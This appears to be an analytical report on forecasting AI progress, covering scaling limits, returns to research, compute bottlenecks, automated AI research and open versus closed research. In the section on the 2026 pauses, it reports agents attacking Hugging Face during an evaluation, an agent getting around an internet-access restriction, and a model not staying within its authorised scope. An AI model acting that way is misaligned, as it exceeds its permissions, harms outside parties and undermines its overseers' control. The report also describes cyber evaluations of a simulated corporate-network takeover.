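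The irreducible loss in the corrected scaling law applies to only one kind of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on a held-out set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. These losses are all far below the law's irreducible loss of 1.82, because that figure describes a different collection of text.

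The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has not clearly reached its lower limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. More efficient methods explain only part of the acceleration, since OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The held-out set used to measure the loss is also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.

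Even if we knew exactly how low loss could go, that would not set a limit on capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose at about half the frontier's rate (95% interval 35 to 75%). Closed models may behave differently. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

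Theory can sometimes give a minimum number of examples for a precisely defined problem. Two points are enough to identify a straight line, while a curve with 100 unknown coefficients generally needs 100. The minimum depends on what the learner already knows about the answer, and nobody knows how little a system would have to learn to do original research in chemistry, for example. A minimum number of examples also doesn't give a minimum number of operations. Computer scientists have struggled to prove strong lower bounds on computation even for exactly stated problems. No known theorem gives the least compute needed for a broad human ability, so theory neither confirms nor rules out Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude.

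### Room that developers can afford to use

A better method may exist but take too much research to find. If each tenfold gain in efficiency took twice as much research as the one before, five such gains would take 31 times as much research as the first one, and twelve would take 4,095 times as much. How quickly research actually gets harder is uncertain, but even if the limit is distant, progress could slow long before anyone reaches it.

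Some of the estimated room also depends on scarce inputs. Training a network with 10^14 parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 2,000 trillion tokens, more than six times Epoch AI's central estimate for the stock of human text. Finding other improvements may require very large experiments. In their growth model of AI-driven research, Davidson and Houlden assume that returns fall steadily to zero at the limit. They warn that returns could instead drop much earlier, because there isn't enough compute for experiments, or stay high until the last order of magnitude.

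They also see the historical record as a reason for scepticism. The largest gain they cite is about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for reaching GPT-2's level of performance, and they don't know of a much larger one over any period. An improvement of 10 orders of magnitude would go far beyond anything researchers have observed.

How much the limit matters to a forecast depends on the pace of progress. At the *Rosetta Stone* rate of sixfold a year, developers would reach the limit of 5 orders of magnitude in *GATE* in the seventh year and the 9.7 orders calculated from Grok 4 in the thirteenth. At the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year, they would gain only about 2 orders in ten years, so the exact limit would hardly matter to a ten-year forecast.

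## What sets the rate at which new methods are found

New methods usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easier ones, so steady progress takes growing effort. AI systems that do research could supply some of that effort, but forecasters disagree about whether they could supply enough to make progress accelerate without more chips or staff.

### The research equation

Economists who study innovation use an equation based on the work of Charles Jones in 1995:

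growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is current efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same capability. R is research input, which includes researchers, the compute they use for experiments, and AI systems that do research. The constant δ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling R raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as methods improve. If β is 0.5 and R stays the same, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

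For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times each time R doubles. This ratio is the return to research.

The return matters most if AI can do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that handle the whole cycle, from formulating questions to testing new models. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of these automated researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes, with a new constant k:

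growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research (λ/β) | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

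With a return of 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months. Real software would reach a limit first. Toby Ord gives another reason for doubt in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Such growth is possible only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, and a laboratory has to train and test each improved system before it can help with the next. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

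Growing budgets can also produce fast progress, so fast progress is not evidence of a return above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models successive development cycles and finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. It also finds that research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

### How fast research gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared research effort with results in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress generally took more and more researchers. Chip density doubled about every two years for four decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

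These results show that β is positive, but they don't show that the return to research is below 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which is a return of almost 5. Denser chips did not replace the people who designed them, so progress in chips did not become self-accelerating.

Estimates for software are lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied computer chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Chess has the best data, thanks to the open-source program Stockfish, and its estimated return was 0.825. They warn that simply dividing efficiency growth by research growth overstates the return for chess, probably by a lot. *GATE* interprets the same study as showing returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software.

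Davidson and Houlden start with the study's estimate for computer vision and adjust it to describe AI research after full automation:

| Adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
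| Returns fall as software approaches its limit | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's range for the return is 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the adjustments are rough judgements, and each is large enough to move the result from one side of 1 to the other. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one. Much of that probability comes from their assumption that progress would initially speed up about eightfold, which does not require a return above 1.

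Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the return for language models directly. Efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The same calculation gives a return of 0.4 if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, and 1.6 if it grows by a factor of 6, as *Rosetta Stone* estimates.

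Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. How much this slows them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how useful the other is.

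Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. If labour and compute start with equal weight in a standard production function and compute stays fixed, R rises by these amounts:

| σ | Rise in research input |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2.58 | about 300 times |

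Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their first model gave 2.58, because compute became much cheaper relative to staff and the companies bought far more of it.

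Whitfill and Wu's other model counts experiments close to the size of a frontier training run. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This model gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It means that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments. In that case, automated research could accelerate on fixed compute only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

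The data cannot show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data for the second model cannot show companies trading experiments for staff. The ratio was probably far off, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

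Davidson and Houlden reply to the pessimistic result by noting that efficiency improved even though laboratories could not run more of the most important experiments over time. Those experiments use almost as much compute as a frontier model, and frontier models grew along with the available compute. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40%. But the researchers had not experienced such a cut, and a team can use the results of earlier experiments for a while.

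Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now calls that pair's earlier findings inconclusive. The team proposes that laboratories randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to vary AI labour, and the cheapest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### AI systems as researchers

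AI already does part of the research, but most figures for its contribution come from the companies that build it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

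In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These results suggest that writing and running the code was no longer the main difficulty, though two cases cannot establish a success rate and stronger models have appeared since.

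| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Choosing between research decisions | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time | Self-reported by Anthropic |
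| Share of research compute used for internal coding inference | Up 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey of technical workers' own estimates |
| Open-ended research | Both results rejected | Independent test by Kirgis and colleagues |

More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole.

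Tadepalli's model quantifies this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most 1/(1 − α)^2.56 times what the people could achieve alone. This ceiling rises steeply as fewer tasks are left to people, from 2.2 times when AI can do 26% of tasks to 5.9 times at half and about 370 times at 90%. Anthropic's 26% is not quite the same as α, since Claude may be able to do tasks that people still lead.

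In this model, research can accelerate by itself only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough and becomes efficient enough to run in large numbers. Tadepalli estimates the return on taking over tasks at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, and both must exceed 1. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback into three links: more research improves efficiency, better efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute.

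Cunningham and colleagues put the first elasticity at 1 and derive a value of 6.5 for the second from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third must then be more than 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

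The threshold may be too low. The value of 6.5 comes from comparing all models, so it probably includes some gains that came from better methods rather than more compute. Within the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues used, the value is about 4, which raises the threshold to 25% per point. The table shows how much stronger the feedback would have to be under each assumption.

| Estimated productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Shortfall at a 15% threshold | Shortfall at a 25% threshold |
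|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4% | 3.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2% | 7 times | 12 times |

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, claims that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence if the self-reported gains are inflated. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The research equation supports this, because a positive β means that some growth in R only offsets rising difficulty. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

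All these calculations average over a period when AI's usefulness to researchers was rising quickly, which is their main weakness. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have corresponded to a 19% gain, above the lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be strengthening.

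Their calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so progress could accelerate even if the research feedback stayed weak.

An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until AI also makes the other part more efficient. Work that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as optimising code, is likely to benefit first.

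### Whether breakthroughs narrow the search

The equation measures the amount of research but not its variety. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that variety matters because new methods combine older ideas. On their account, a successful method attracts so many researchers that fewer people develop alternatives that might lead to its successor.

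Researchers analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used a program to pick the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, then measured how unevenly attention was spread over all keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 for extreme concentration. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year of the transformer, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

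The researchers also followed 3.7 million authors. Of 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. The net shift toward AI was smaller, because the other 46% include moves out of AI.

Lu and colleagues count ideas by treating every noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and dead after three years below that standard. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods, separated by the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and more sharply after the transformer. They found a similar pattern in structural biology.

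The changes in vocabulary and careers are well documented, but their link to future discoveries is not. Vocabulary is an imperfect measure of new methods because a new method can be named with old words, and a fashionable term may describe nothing new. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that compute, investment and commercial demand grew at the same time as transformer research, so the study cannot isolate the transformer's effect. The data omit unpublished work at AI companies, where much frontier research takes place.

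The fitted curves are weak evidence of exhaustion. Each has six adjustable values, and the middle period contains only about six yearly observations, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. Lu and colleagues say that the period since large language models arrived is too short for a firm conclusion.

Concentration may also be efficient for a while, since a promising method deserves attention. The study does not measure the return to research, but it gives good reason to watch whether that return falls as the field converges. If its argument is right, doubling the number of researchers working on the same method will add less than the equation predicts.

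### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories can also choose to slow down. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July evaluation. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

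In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would then "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to Reuters, the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Development evidently continued, since Epoch AI has tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

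A two-week pause is too short to see in the data. At 14 points a year, it would reduce progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about half a point, but a frontier model's score is uncertain by around three points in either direction. Longer pauses and cancelled releases could matter more. Public indexes include only models that outsiders can test, so cancelling a release can make progress at the frontier seem to have stalled even if the research succeeded.

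A slowdown in measured progress in late 2026 or 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence that methods are running out than the same slowdown a few years earlier. In the research equation, a pause temporarily lowers R and leaves β unchanged. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody stops to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks, so their forecasts describe what might be technically possible rather than what laboratories will choose to do. To tell whether a slowdown came from a pause or from methods running out, forecasters would need to know how much staff time and compute each company kept using for research during the pause.

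## How open research speeds or slows discovery

When a laboratory publishes a method, other laboratories can use it without repeating the work, but the inventor has less time to profit from the method. Openness can therefore make each discovery more useful to the field while giving companies less reason to pay for new ones. There is good evidence that openness spreads methods quickly, but the evidence that it leads to more new methods comes mostly from sciences other than AI.

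### What publication saves and what it costs

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the one idea in a hundred that works, and each can test one idea a week. If they keep their failures secret and test ideas in random order, the first laboratory finds the answer after about 10 weeks on average, and a typical laboratory after about 50. If they share every result and never test the same idea twice, all ten have the answer after five or six weeks on average. In this example, sharing less than doubles the speed of the first discovery, but a typical laboratory gets the answer about nine times as fast.

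Openness should speed discovery more when each result suggests the next one. For example, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun publish their code with every record, so the next contestant starts from the best version so far. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes that the inventors missed.

Openness gives companies less reason to invest in research. If a method costs $100 million to develop and rivals need a year to copy it, the inventor must earn an extra $8.3 million a month to recover the cost in that time. If rivals need only four months, it must earn an extra $25 million a month. Companies still publish when they profit in other ways, such as by selling computing services or attracting staff. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that firms that let researchers publish could pay them less.

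The prospect of a lead also persuades investors to pay for very large computing clusters. Ten laboratories with a tenth of the chips each can try more small ideas than one large laboratory, but none of them can test whether a method works at full scale. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a shortage of compute pushes laboratories to try risky designs that might save a lot of it. A company with a huge training run has more to lose from a failed experiment and may prefer a proven design.

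### Evidence from mice and genes

The best causal evidence comes from biology, where access to research tools changed for reasons unrelated to how promising each tool was. *Of Mice and Academics* (Fiona Murray and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds and put strict conditions on their use. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that gave academics much easier access to these mice.

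Murray and colleagues compared how often papers about these mice were cited, before and after the change, with citations to papers about mice that the agreements did not cover. Citations to papers about the covered mice rose by roughly a fifth relative to the others. Much of the increase came from researchers new to the mice and from new lines of research. Easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, the harm that defenders of strong property rights would expect.

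In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) studied the effects of restricting access to research. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA, and it restricted the use of about 1,700 genes that it had sequenced first. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, at most two years later. Williams estimates that they reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%. The effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

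Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents, by contrast, made no important difference to later research on average. One possible reason is that patent applicants have to disclose the invention, while Celera used contracts to control who could use its data. If so, restricting access harms research more than ownership does.

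Sharing can also narrow the range of approaches researchers try. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) ran a programming contest in computational biology and varied whether contestants could see one another's solutions while they worked or only at the end. Early sharing helped contestants improve existing solutions, but they tried fewer approaches. This fits the narrowing that Lu and colleagues found in computer science after the transformer was introduced.

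These results only partly carry over to AI. An open-weight model is a good equivalent of an engineered mouse, because researchers can modify it and run experiments that its developer never considered. Many people modify and experiment with such models. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the platform Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. But most of these are adaptations for particular uses, so their number is a poor measure of discovery.

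AI differs from mouse genetics most in the cost of experiments. A biologist with a grant could do valuable work once the right mouse was available, but someone who knows how to train a frontier model still needs enormous amounts of compute to do it. Openness therefore probably does less to bring new groups into frontier AI research than it did in mouse genetics, and helps them more with studying and improving smaller models.

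The studies also provide little evidence about incentives at the scale of AI. Academic grants paid for many of the mice, while private investors pay for frontier models and expect a return. If a loss at the middle of Williams's range applied to AI and cut the exponential growth rate of efficiency by a quarter, a gain of 6 times a year would fall to about 3.8 times. That would be a large loss, but a company could more than make up for it if secrecy let it raise several times as much money.

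### Where five methods came from

Private laboratories paid for the decisive work on five of the most important methods in today's models and published how four of those methods worked.

| Method | Main early work | Who paid | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | Paper and code |
| Scaling laws | 2017–2022 | Baidu, OpenAI, DeepMind | Equations and charts |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017–2022 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Methods, with some code and data |
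| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 2024 | OpenAI | Results but not the method |
| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek | Paper and model parameters |

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at the University of Montreal, gave a translation network attention, a mechanism for looking back at any word in the original sentence. Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need*, from a team at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the rest of the older design. The larger model in the paper took only three and a half days to train on eight chips, so many other groups could have afforded the experiment. A year later, OpenAI used the transformer in its first GPT model. Google lost much of its lead in language models by publishing the design, but publication gave the field the largest single efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace.

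Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese company, showed in 2017 that a network's error falls predictably as its training data grows, a relationship known as a scaling law. OpenAI's Jared Kaplan and colleagues extended the idea to model size and compute in 2020, but their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong. Because they had published it, DeepMind was able to test it and publish a correction in 2022. DeepMind did not release the data behind its own fit, however, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from a figure before they could find further errors in 2024. They could have found those errors much sooner if DeepMind had published the data with the paper.

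**Learning from human feedback.** In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. People chose the better attempt in each of about 900 pairs of short clips, and the system learned to predict their choices. Academics, including Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas, had already experimented with human feedback. OpenAI later applied the method to language, and in 2022 people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI described the training but kept the models' parameters private. In 2023, a team at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation, which gets similar results without training a separate model to predict human choices. Many open-weight developers now use it.

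Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. In the same year, a team from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI made a major advance by applying reinforcement learning to reasoning in o1-preview, released in September 2024, but it withheld the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

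DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer finances, published its own method with DeepSeek-R1 four months later. In R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without worked examples of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper also described two approaches that had failed for DeepSeek, which saved other teams from discovering this themselves. The method spread despite secrecy, but several laboratories had to work it out separately.

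**GRPO.** DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. The older algorithm trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

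If two of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

DeepSeek introduced the GRPO training algorithm in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, and it spread widely after R1 used it. In March 2025, two months after R1 appeared, Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore showed that GRPO divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, a bias that taught models to make wrong answers longer. They also published a corrected version, and the Olmo 3 team was among those that built on such corrections.

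In each case, the laboratory that paid for the main advance also built on work that others had published. Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable innovations, such as modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. GRPO shows that a smaller laboratory can also contribute an important method, though this method reduced the compute needed for a kind of training that others had developed.

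These five histories cannot show whether open or secret research discovers more, because they leave out any method that a company still keeps secret.

### What laboratories have stopped publishing

Leading US laboratories now publish much less about their best models than they did before 2020. OpenAI released the full parameters of GPT-2 in 2019 and described GPT-3's size and training data in 2020. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and safety. It did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025.

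Google has also become more cautious about publishing its research. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI and that researchers found it harder to publish results that might help competitors. Six months is longer than the four months between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, so competitors may rediscover a method before the paper appears.

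The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and in the companies assessed may explain some of the decline, but the decline is consistent with the other evidence.

Companies also change how open they are. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu did the opposite, opening its ERNIE 4.5 models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of releasing more closed models.

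Releasing a model's weights is different from publishing the research behind it. An outside team can run and modify an open-weight model without knowing what data its developer used or which experiments failed. A closed laboratory can publish an important method without releasing a model. Open research could therefore decline without a drop in the number of open-weight releases.

### How far behind open-weight models are

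Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its later estimate for the period since January 2026 was an average of four months and 8 points.

The time lag and the score gap between open and closed models can change separately, as they did with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The best closed model in the data at the time was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to nearly 8 points, but the lag at Kimi K2.6's level was still five months.

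The lag of a single model is also very uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had beaten the low end of that range eight months earlier, while a score at the high end would have put Kimi K2.6 ahead of every closed model then available. An average over many models is more reliable, but a change in the average lag from three months to four could easily be noise.

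The choice of test matters too. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several organisations compared it with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured its hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated its general ability, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

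| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

One simulated attack requires a model to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It could not tell from the test whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long period.

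AISI's range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But the improvement may not have lasted, because GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before the large advances of April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later UK and US test, the best open-weight model was still far behind the leading US models at developing software exploits. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, at six to seven months, and the lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly at about seven months.

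Open-weight models also look better on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared when open and closed models first passed a series of scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely explanation is that some developers trained on public test questions or adjusted their models to do well on similar ones. Some of the difference could be measurement error. To keep their questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

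The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Both results may be right because they cover different skills, but together they give little support to claims that open-weight models are steadily closing the gap.

For users, how far open models lag may matter less than whether they are good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

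### Following and inventing

A short lag shows that followers catch up quickly, but not that they invent faster. If closed models gained 14 points a year and open-weight models reached every score four months later, both groups would improve at the same rate. The lag would be the same whether the followers copied every method or invented every method themselves.

Open-weight developers have not taken the lead, but this is only weak evidence against openness. They usually have much less compute, so they could trail even if they were better at invention. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A laboratory that stays four months behind with a tenth of the compute must be using what it has efficiently, but that efficiency may come from copying.

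Copying is easier than inventing because a follower knows that the goal is possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML results, found that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 but only four months to produce a capable reasoning model after o1-preview. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that, within seven months, nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

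The lag also leaves out much of what openness contributes. Closed laboratories read published papers, so a method that DeepSeek publishes can improve OpenAI's models as well as Alibaba's. If everyone gains equally, the whole field moves faster and the lag doesn't change. Measuring the effect on invention would require comparing the frontier's progress with and without publication, and nobody can observe both.

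Public scores can understate a leader's advantage because a company may use its best model internally for months before outsiders can test it. When this happens, closed laboratories are further ahead of open ones than their released models suggest.

### Catching up by distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader trained it. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Learning to imitate a complete solution gives a model much more information than a pass-or-fail grade would.

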